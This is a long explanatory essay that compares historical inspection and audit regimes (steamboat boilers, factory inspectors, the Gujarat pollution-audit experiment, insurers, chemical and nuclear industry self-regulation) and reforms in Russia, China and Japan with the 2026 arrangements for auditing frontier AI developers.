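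Further tests, using false dates for the law, support the view that something important changed around 1852. The results were not unusual for 1848 or 1850, and they were weaker for 1854 and 1856 than for the true date.

The Act's benefit shrank over time. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and estimated that without the Act there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual figure of 2.2. By 1860 the estimate had fallen to 3.7, while the actual figure was still 2.2. Across all traffic in those eight years, the difference comes to about 80 explosions.

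Other changes may explain part of that difference. Before about 1850 a boat's engine drove the pump that fed its boilers, so the water could run dangerously low while the boat stood at a dock with its engine stopped and its fires burning. Most explosions happened at docks. A separate pump, called the doctor, solved this problem and came into wide use just before the Act. Reliable glass water-level gauges appeared at about the same time, and manufacturers replaced brittle cast-iron boiler heads with wrought iron.

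Owners and engineers were also learning why boilers exploded. In the 1830s the government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few people on the rivers read the results until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents summarised them in a report with a print run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suspect that this research saved more lives than the inspectors did, but they did not measure its effect.

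The effects of the law are hard to separate from those of the new equipment, because the 1852 Act required steam gauges and a reliable water supply for stationary boats. The Act probably made reluctant owners buy equipment that careful owners already had. Langlois and colleagues do not compare passenger boats with boats that carried no passengers, which stayed under the 1838 system for many years. That comparison could help to separate the two causes.

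Even the stronger system could fail badly. In April 1865 local officials let the *Sultana* sail with a poorly repaired boiler and far more people than it was built to carry. It exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a single national authority.

### What made inspection work

Inspectors needed the power to enter mills, but this was not enough. The visitors of 1802 had that power and hardly used it, since they were unpaid and their careers did not depend on the work.

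The steamboat Acts suggest that it matters who pays the inspector, although Congress changed the source of his pay and the technical standard at the same time. Even an honest inspector had no pressure test to apply under the 1838 Act, and an inspector who depended on the owner's fee might have carried out the 1852 test carelessly. Private insurers later inspected their customers' boilers on land, so an inspection could still be sound when the owner paid for it.

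Britain's compromise of 1850 is better evidence that a clear standard helps enforcement. The inspectors kept the same salaries and powers, but they could now detect an offence by looking at a clock. However, the inspectors Horner and Stuart enforced the same laws very differently, so enforcement depended on the inspector even when the office was well designed.

Published reports helped in Britain because newspapers, workers and members of Parliament were ready to use them. Steamboat passengers, who travelled together for a few days and then separated, had no organisation like the British workers' short-time committees, which campaigned for a shorter working day. Pressure for steamboat laws came from public anger after disasters rather than from a permanent campaign, which may be why Congress acted in bursts.

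### Were these laws really grafts?

The Factory Acts were grafts in the sense that factory owners kept their property and their votes on how to run their companies. But political power was shifting. The Reform Act of 1832 had given more middle-class men the vote and given industrial towns such as Manchester their own members of Parliament, which if anything strengthened the mill owners. Most male factory workers could not vote until 1867 or later, so the widening franchise does not explain the Acts of 1833 to 1850, though it may help explain why later governments extended them. By 1911, as Sidney Webb wrote in his preface to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation*, rules that had begun with a small group of apprentices covered every manual worker in manufacturing.

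The Ten Hours movement is a stronger reason to doubt that inspectors succeeded on their own. Adult workers supported limits on children's hours partly to shorten their own day, according to The Peel Web, so they had a personal stake in enforcement. They also had allies among landowners, who were fighting the mill owners over the Corn Laws, the taxes that kept imported grain expensive. Parliament repealed those taxes in 1846 and passed the Ten Hours Act a year later. The inspectors worked for a state whose ruling class was divided, and the landowners were glad to see the mill owners regulated.

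The steamboat Act of 1852 added safety rules to an existing industry, but it also moved the final decision on whether a boat was safe to sail from the owner to a government official. A boat could not get a licence to carry passengers without a certificate from the inspectors. The 1838 Act had also required a certificate, but from an inspector whom the owner paid. British factory inspectors could prosecute a mill owner but could not stop him from opening his mill, so they depended much more on workers, newspapers and friendly politicians.

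## Auditors, insurers and industry bodies: who pays the checker

The steamboat inspectors of 1838 took their fees from the owners whose boilers they approved. Private auditors who check a company's accounts, food safety or pollution still work in much the same way. The company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Most plans for auditing AI developers keep this arrangement, although an experiment in India found that such an arrangement can make audits nearly worthless.

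### Why an auditor may look away

Suppose an audit firm expects $10 million in future profits from Larkfield, the invented AI developer. An unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing Larkfield as a client by 50 percentage points, so it would cost the firm $5 million on average. A false favourable report would cost the firm money only if someone found out. If the chance of that is 5 percent and the firm would then lose $40 million in fines and other business, the false report would cost $2 million on average. A firm that cared only about money would therefore approve Larkfield's controls even if they were inadequate.

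If someone re-checked enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 20 percent, a false report would have an expected cost of $8 million, and the auditor would do better financially by reporting honestly. The same would be true if someone other than Larkfield chose the auditor, because the auditor would no longer lose a client by giving an unfavourable report.

A ban on fees that depend on the result helps much less. The auditor earns the same this year whatever it writes, but Larkfield can still hire a more lenient firm next year. An auditor also need not be dishonest to be lenient. The business scholar Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

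### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced compulsory pollution audits because government inspections were not working. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

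Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, and chose 233 of them at random for the new system. The other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
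- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of doing the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

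Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with independent readings in both groups. The clearest sign of cheating was the number of readings just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it. These are the figures for dust and soot in chimney smoke.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Re-checked readings just below the limit |
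|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Better auditors do not explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, where telling the truth did not lose them business.

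Plants in the new group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the old group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the improvement was in wastewater. The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

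Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened severe penalties for small violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Owners responded to accurate reports when they had reason to fear that the regulator would act on them.

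The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the group got the whole package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. Money raised for the study funded the pool, so a permanent system would need a tax or a levy on the plants. According to the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research centre that Duflo co-founded, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its ordinary audit rules in 2015.

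An AI auditor has a harder job than the auditors in Gujarat, who compared samples with a numerical limit. Two AI evaluators might in good faith reach different conclusions about the same model, which would make it harder to base pay on accuracy. There are also very few frontier developers, and it takes time to learn how each one works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

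### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

By the end of 2026, four arrangements were in place or on the way. The developer chooses the auditor in all of them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 laws | The company that wants an audit | That company | That company; the state can discipline the auditor |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The developer; the attorney general if it broke the law |
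| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the contract | The evaluator and the developer; others if the contract allows | The developer |
| White House Accord | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The board |

California regulates AI auditors but does not require companies to hire them. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency must decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a company under assessment pay the verifier at market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Each verifier must report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. Companies have some reason to pay for an audit because a court can consider a completed one if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it does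 not settle the case.

The law could have created a stronger public body. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version set up a state commission to write audit standards. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency, advised by working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, came up with the idea for the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

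A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove that auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. But the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with that company for a year after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

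Illinois made audits compulsory, which neither California nor New York has done, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that a developer can have no financial tie to the auditor except the fee, which cannot depend on the result. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over whatever the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can set security conditions.

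The auditor must explain each way the developer fell short and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so an investigator could request it later.

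The main advantage of the Illinois system is publication, because a competitor, journalist or former employee may notice that a favourable report is wrong. Its main weakness is that the audit measures compliance with a law that lets the developer set much of the standard. An honest auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed a weak safety framework. The developer also makes the first decision about what to withhold from the public and the state.

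Embedded evaluators check a developer from inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is present during a training run can notice problems that would never appear in an annual report. But no law requires either company to keep its promise, so the developer decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement. Access may matter more here than money. METR examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack, and it would need the company's permission to come back. It has said that it does not take payment for evaluating developers' models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

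The White House Accord has the fewest rules about auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that it does not say who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain if developers had to use accredited firms. Her criticism is sound, but the standards she lists would still let the developer choose and pay its auditor.

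None of these arrangements has the combination that worked in Gujarat, where someone other than the audited company chose the auditor, the auditor was paid from a common pool, and a second team repeated some of the tests.

### An insurer that pays for the explosion

Owners also paid for most boiler inspections on land, but the inspectors had a better reason to be careful. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections, so it had to pay the claim if its inspector missed a crack and the boiler exploded.

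Suppose a boiler has a 1 percent chance of exploding in a year and an explosion would cost the insurer $20,000. The insurer expects to lose $200 a year. If a $50 inspection halves the risk, it saves the insurer $100 on average, so the insurer will pay for it even if no law requires it. The insurer can also charge more for an old boiler, which gives the owner a reason to replace it, or refuse to insure a boiler that the owner will not repair.

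Hartford spent a large part of its premiums on inspection and learned in detail why boilers failed. Insured boilers had a good record, but this exaggerates the effect of insurance, because careful owners were probably more likely to buy it. Owners could also choose not to insure. After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers, and a national engineering code followed. Many states then accepted an insurer's inspection instead of a government one. So boiler insurance worked best once the law made it hard to avoid inspection.

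Boilers also suited insurers because there were thousands of similar ones, they exploded often enough for an insurer to estimate the risk, and one explosion did not cause others. Frontier AI has none of these advantages. Millions of customers may use the same model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

An insurer also cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and the developer's policy pays at most $300 million. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would save society an average of $100 million a year, but the insurer only $300,000. The insurer has no financial reason to demand a precaution that costs more than $300,000 a year.

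### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered clauses from January 2026 that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no current plans to use them. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, which may become more cautious if they have to bear the losses themselves.

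Developers also found it hard to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though some of its sources put the figure lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large claims.

A developer that an insurer refuses to cover can still train and release models. No general US rule requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. A developer with Anthropic's cash reserves could pay for most ordinary accidents itself. A refusal would matter more if a law, a lender or a large customer required insurance.

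Some insurers have begun to combine cover with testing, as Hartford did. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), founded in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents along with a standard and a certificate called AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute have announced a product that pairs this certificate with an ordinary security audit and repeats the technical tests every three months. The insurer has its own money at risk, and the frequent tests suit software that changes quickly. But the product is for businesses that sell or use AI agents, and it gives nobody a say over whether a frontier developer starts a training run.

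### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Companies in the same industry sometimes check each other because an accident at one can hurt them all. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care a few years later. The association's members had to accept codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning. For many years, though, the association did not require outside checks on whether members followed the codes, and it did not publicly expel those that broke them.

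Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. A company with dirty plants could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to clean them up.

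Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the question again in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their statistical methods were meant to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The estimate depends on how well their method accounted for companies' reasons for joining, but two studies with different designs found no benefit.

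In a companion paper, also from 2013, the same researchers found the opposite for accidents, and estimated that membership cut the number at a plant by about 69 percent. A company loses workers, equipment and production when its plant explodes, while its neighbours suffer much of the harm from its pollution. The programme may have helped managers avoid losses they already wanted to avoid. If so, AI developers might share useful methods for stopping the theft of model weights, but have more trouble agreeing to burdensome measures that mainly protect other people.

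### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had made sure the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it. By the end of 1979 the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other and share such lessons.

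*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes how the institute worked. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power throughout the country. Teams of institute staff and experienced employees from other companies spent about two weeks at a plant watching people work, then rated it from 1 (best) to 5. The institute kept the ratings from the public but showed them to chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the other executives whose businesses he was endangering.

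A bad rating could also raise a company's insurance premiums. The companies' mutual insurer required membership of the institute and considered its assessments when setting premiums. Since the companies jointly owned the insurer, each would help pay for another's accident.

Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that its management had failed, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that the institute's influence depended on the regulator, because a chief executive who ignored his peers knew that the government could close his plant.

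Safety improved a great deal. A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and one or two a year by the early 1990s. The regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and operators gained experience, so the institute does not deserve all the credit. Both the institute and the regulator failed to catch a serious problem in time at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

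### What the AI developers' meetings lack

Like the nuclear companies, the Accord's signatories are a small group, and their chief executives personally promised the regular meetings on safety standards. The signatories also have some reason to fear each other's accidents, because the break-ins of 2026 led to an investigation of several companies. But California sued only OpenAI, and a competitor could gain customers from OpenAI's troubles.

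| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | AI developers' meetings in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of members | No regular outside check | Teams from other companies | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Comparison of members | No common safety rating | Ratings shown to all chief executives | None agreed |
| Effect on insurance | None built in | Membership required; ratings affect premiums | None |
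| Government power behind it | Regulators enforced pollution laws, not the codes | Regulator could shut a plant | No federal power to stop a training run |

Competition makes the nuclear industry's peer inspections hard for AI developers to copy. American electricity companies mostly served separate areas at prices set by state regulators, so a company lost little by showing another company's staff how it ran its plant. An OpenAI employee who inspected Anthropic's training runs would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Developers could use outside inspectors and compare only the results, but they would still need a common way to score those results.

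The nuclear companies also knew, when they inspected each other, that a federal agency could close a plant. No American agency has comparable power over the AI developers, so for now their meetings look more like Responsible Care than the nuclear inspections.

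## Reforms carried out by the old elite: Russia, China and Japan

When Russia freed its serfs in 1861, the government let their former owners draft the documents that set how much land each village would get. AI developers have a similar role under California's SB 53, which requires them to follow a safety framework but lets them write it. Russia, China and Japan all began large reforms from above in the 1860s, after foreign powers exposed how weak they were. The people who carried out these reforms stood to lose very different amounts.

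### How Russian landowners divided the land

Russian serfs belonged to a noble's estate and owed its owner unpaid labour, money or goods. The owner could flog them, sell them or exile them to Siberia. Tsar Alexander II decided to end the system after Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856. That year he told the Moscow nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom "from above" than to wait for it to happen "from below". But he also had reason to fear the nobles. Conspirators had murdered his grandfather, Paul I, in 1801, partly because Paul had tried to guarantee serfs a minimum amount of land.

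The law of 1861 gave serfs their personal freedom at once, but they had to pay for most of their land. Until the landowner agreed to sell, they went on working for him or paying him. If he did, the state paid him and the village repaid the state over 49 years. The whole village was responsible for the debt, and nobody could leave without paying off his share.

Each landowner had a year to write a charter setting out the peasants' land and what they owed for it, and did not have to consult them. According to *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015), landowners used the charters to cut the peasants' fields, move them to different land and keep the most fertile soil. The government had given landowners the job because it had few surveyors and no national land register, and knew little about what happened on private estates. Regulators who depend on AI developers for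 information are in much the same position.

The government appointed "peace arbitrators" to check the charters and settle disputes, but chose them from the nobility. Landowners shunned the arbitrators who sympathised with the peasants, complained about them to the capital and sometimes attacked them. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, who served as an arbitrator, wrote, "They want to thrash me and bring me to court." Two newly appointed ministers who opposed the reform made charters easier to approve, until a charter could take effect without the peasants' consent. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863.

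### Why the freed serfs rebelled

To measure how peasants reacted, Finkel and colleagues used a chronicle of peasant unrest that Soviet historians had compiled from police, ministry and estate records. They coded 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871. They compared former serfs with peasants on state and royal land, whose legal position did not change in 1861. A bad harvest should have affected both groups, so a rise in unrest among former serfs alone would suggest that the reform caused it.

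The most common disturbance was a refusal to work, pay or accept the terms of liberation. The table compares the rate of refusals after the reform with the rate in 1851–60.

| | 1861–62 | 1863–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Former serfs | Up 720% | Down 21% |
| State and royal peasants | Down 39%, but not statistically clear | Up 81% |

In a typical province, refusals by former serfs rose from about one a year to more than nine. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. The later increase among state peasants amounts to about one extra refusal per province every 11 years, and it looks large only because they had rarely protested before. In Chernigov, in what is now Ukraine, more than 26,000 peasants protested against their landlords, and armed villagers attacked the troops sent to stop them. The army used more than 80 regiments against peasants across the empire.

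The Soviet historians wanted to document class struggle, and the interior ministry reported on peasants more often between 1858 and 1862. Finkel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison twice, once using only an archive made up mainly of political police records and once using only the years of frequent reporting. The estimated rise was smaller both times but still large.

The chronicle gives a cause for a little over half of the disturbances. Of the 387 that concerned liberation, 350 arose from anger at its terms. These protests were more common where the soil was fertile, and where both landowners and peasants therefore had the most to gain from control of the land. Many peasants could not believe that the tsar had intended such a bad bargain. They expected him to announce a second, real liberation and to support them against the nobles.

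This is good evidence that the reform provoked unrest, but weaker evidence that the landowners' control of the charters caused it. The law itself disappointed peasants by making them pay for fields they considered their own, and there was no comparison group of provinces where state officials wrote the charters. Unrest fell sharply from 1863. Landowners and arbitrators had completed most of the charters by then, but Finkel and colleagues think the army may have been the main reason for the fall.

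Finkel and Gehlbach's *The Tocqueville Paradox* later turned the Russian case into a general model, in which people judge a reform against what it promised. In this model, a more ambitious reform can achieve more and also cause more unrest, even when its opponents carry it out. Suppose a law promises each family 10 acres and local landowners hand over 7. A law that promises 14 might get the family 9. The family would have more land but be 5 acres short instead of 3, so it would be angrier and more likely to rebel.

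The same problem is common elsewhere because, as Finkel and Gehlbach point out, the people who know enough to carry out a reform are often the ones who will lose most from it. When post-communist Russia privatised its state companies, their managers and employees organised the early stages. Russian peasants could see which field they had lost, but the people an AI safety rule is meant to protect have nothing so visible to check, so they may not protest if the rule is weakly applied until there is an accident.

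### Emancipation still made Russia richer

The reform was an economic success despite the unrest. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) found large gains in farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition. The American Economic Association's summary, *This land is my land* (2018), reports that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's national income by 17.7 percent in the second half of the nineteenth century. Output rose by 16 percent in agriculture and 37 percent in industry.

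They reached these results by comparing provinces where serfs were common with provinces where they were rare, before and after 1861. The share of serfs in the rural population ranged from 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk to 83 percent in Mogilev, according to a 2017 draft by Markevich and Zhuravskaya. They allowed for the pace at which each province was already developing.

The gains came mainly from better incentives. Under serfdom, if a family raised its harvest from 10 sacks to 12, the landlord might demand 2 more sacks the next year, so the family had good reason not to work harder. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In 1861 the law fixed what former serfs owed, and a family could keep any extra grain. About three-quarters of the gains appeared within ten years. Peasants also chose crops that suited their local climate better. Children born to former serf families after emancipation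 grew up 0.78 centimetres taller, on average, than they would have under serfdom.

The land transfer worked much less well and cancelled almost half of the benefit. Village communes, not landowners, caused most of this loss. In many villages the commune could redistribute fields among its members from time to time, so a family that improved its field might lose it to a neighbour. Communes that let families keep the same fields did not have this problem.

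These findings are compatible with the rebellions, because Finkel and colleagues measured anger in the first years after emancipation, while Markevich and Zhuravskaya measured output and health over decades. A peasant could be better off than under serfdom and still believe, correctly, that his landlord had cheated him. The economic results suggest that a reform can work under hostile landowners if it limits their discretion. A fixed payment, like the fixed factory hours that Britain adopted in 1850, was easy for both sides to check.

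### Fewer seats where peasants had protested most

In 1864 Alexander II created elected assemblies, called zemstvos, in most of European Russia. They could raise local taxes and spend the money on schools, health care and other services. The assemblies gave peasants some formal power, and those with more peasant seats spent more on services and taxed nobles more. But officials in St Petersburg fixed the number of seats for each group in each district. On average, rural landowners had 47 percent of the seats, owners of town property 12.5 percent and peasants 40.5 percent. Peasants had a majority in only 8 of 365 districts.

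Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, asked whether peasants got more seats where they had protested more often. Most theories predict they would, because rulers give way to groups that can threaten them. Acemoglu and Robinson predict the opposite. They argue, in a separate theory from the one about captured democracy, that rulers share power when they cannot otherwise credibly promise to share wealth.

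Suppose a revolt would be worth 60 to the peasants, and the nobles will hand over 10 in any year when the peasants can threaten one. The peasants can threaten a revolt this year, so they get 10 now. If they expect to be able to do so in 80 percent of the next nine years, they can expect another 72, for a total of 82, and the nobles can keep all their political power. If they expect to be a threat in only 20 percent of those years, they can expect just 18 more, for a total of 28. That is less than a revolt is worth, so the nobles have to give them a permanent share of power to prevent one.

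Dower and colleagues measured unrest as the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a district had any. Peasants got fewer seats in the more restless districts, but in a simple comparison their share was only about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district than in a fairly quiet one. The records of unrest are incomplete, which can hide a real relationship, so Dower and colleagues used the earlier extent of serfdom to predict unrest and compared that prediction with the number of seats. With this method, the estimated share of peasant seats was 48.3 percent in a quieter district and 38.5 percent in a more restless one.

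The larger estimate adjusts for population, soil and distance from Moscow, and assumes that serfdom affected the number of seats only through unrest. That assumption may not hold, because officials based the seats partly on property and nobles may have owned more land where serfs were common. However, predicting unrest from religious divisions instead of serfdom gave broadly similar results.

The study by Dower and colleagues does not fully support Acemoglu and Robinson. Their theory implies that frequent unrest should have helped peasants most where they had no assembly, because threats would have been their only way to get anything. Dower and colleagues found the reverse when they looked at the growth of rural schools. A simpler explanation is that officials gave fewer seats to peasants they feared. In Solikamsk, one of the most turbulent districts, officials gave landowning nobles more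 seats than there were nobles qualified to fill them.

### China's Western weapons and Confucian examinations

China's Qing dynasty also had urgent reasons to reform. The Taiping Rebellion had killed millions of people since 1850, and British and French troops had occupied Beijing in 1860. From 1861, senior officials set up arsenals, shipyards and schools for Western languages and science, in what historians call the Self-Strengthening Movement. Li Hongzhang became the most powerful of these officials.

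Supporters of China's Self-Strengthening Movement wanted to keep Chinese learning as the substance of the state and use Western learning as a technique. The scholar Feng Guifen suggested something similar in 1861, but the official Zhang Zhidong made the slogan for this idea famous only in 1898, after the movement had ended. The reforms were layered on top of the old institutions, since the court kept its authority and the examinations that selected officials still tested the Confucian classics.

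Ambitious young men in China had little reason to study engineering, because they could become officials by writing essays on the Confucian classics. In 1867 Woren, one of the court's most respected scholars, objected to teaching astronomy and mathematics at the government's language school. The court overruled him, but few good candidates applied. From 1872 the government sent 120 boys to study in the United States. It called them home in 1881, before most had finished, partly because officials thought they were becoming too American.

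Officials also controlled new businesses through an arrangement called "official supervision and merchant management". The largest was the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, founded in 1872 to compete with foreign shipping lines. Merchants bought its shares and at first ran it, while Li arranged government loans and gave it contracts to carry tax grain. Li could protect the merchants from competitors and other officials, but China had no company law until 1904, so shareholders had little defence if he or another official replaced the managers or demanded money.

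Official protection could also prevent growth. Li obtained a ten-year monopoly for a cotton mill in Shanghai in the early 1880s, but the mill did not start production until 1890. Albert Feuerwerker, in *China's Early Industrialization* (1958), argued that official interference in such companies discouraged private investment and helped hold back Chinese industry.

### How the defeat of 1895 changed the story

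Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95, destroying or capturing Li's northern fleet and forcing China to give up Taiwan and pay a huge indemnity. Many historians concluded that Self-Strengthening had failed because it adopted foreign weapons but left institutions unchanged. Mary Wright's *The Last Stand of Chinese Conservatism* (1957) made the classic case, arguing that a modern state was incompatible with the Confucian order the reformers wanted to save.

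Benjamin Elman challenged this explanation in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms into Scientific and Technological Failure* (2004). Before the war, many observers thought that China's arsenals and navy were at least as good as Japan's. China had the two largest battleships in either fleet. Elman argued that after China's defeat in 1895, people treated the real technical progress of the previous thirty years as if it had been doomed from the start.

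Elman is right that one war is a poor test of thirty years of work. The arsenals would have been the same if China had won a close naval battle. But the older explanation is still partly right. Li's northern fleet did most of the fighting, while the southern fleets, which answered to other regional officials, largely stayed out of the war. Better shipyards could not have solved that problem, because it came from how the court and regional officials divided power.

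In 2024 a commenter on an internet forum cited the Qing reforms as an example of how hard it is to improve institutions, and doubted that the comparison suggested anything beyond pausing AI to gain time. The comment relied on the view that the reforms simply failed, which Elman disputes.

### Japan's reformers took power from their lords

Japan's reforms also came from above. In 1868 samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and took control in the name of Emperor Meiji. Most of the new leaders were middle- and lower-ranking samurai from a few south-western domains. Japan then had more than 260 domains, each with a hereditary lord who collected taxes and kept his own soldiers.

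The new government removed the lords in stages. In 1869 they formally returned their lands to the emperor but stayed on as governors. In 1871 the government brought roughly 10,000 troops from friendly domains to Tokyo and then abolished all the domains. It replaced them with prefectures under governors it appointed and could dismiss. The lords kept a tenth of their domains' revenue as income, and the government took over their debts, which made resistance less attractive.

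In 1873 Japan's government replaced the old harvest taxes, which varied from place to place, with a national cash tax of 3 percent of land value. The owner of a field worth 100 yen owed 3 yen whether the harvest was good or bad. Villagers measured their own fields, as Russian landowners had drafted their own charters, but Japanese officials checked the results and often insisted on higher values. After peasants protested in 1876, the government cut the rate to 2.5 percent. The reform gave landowners secure titles but tenants nothing similar.

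The samurai lost the most. Their hereditary stipends took up roughly a third of government spending, and in 1876 the government forced them to exchange the stipends for bonds. Holders of the largest stipends received bonds worth five years' income at 5 percent interest, which left them with a quarter of their old income. Holders of the smallest received bonds worth 14 years' income at 7 percent, which left them with 98 percent. But these stipends had been too small to live on comfortably, and inflation soon reduced the value of the interest.

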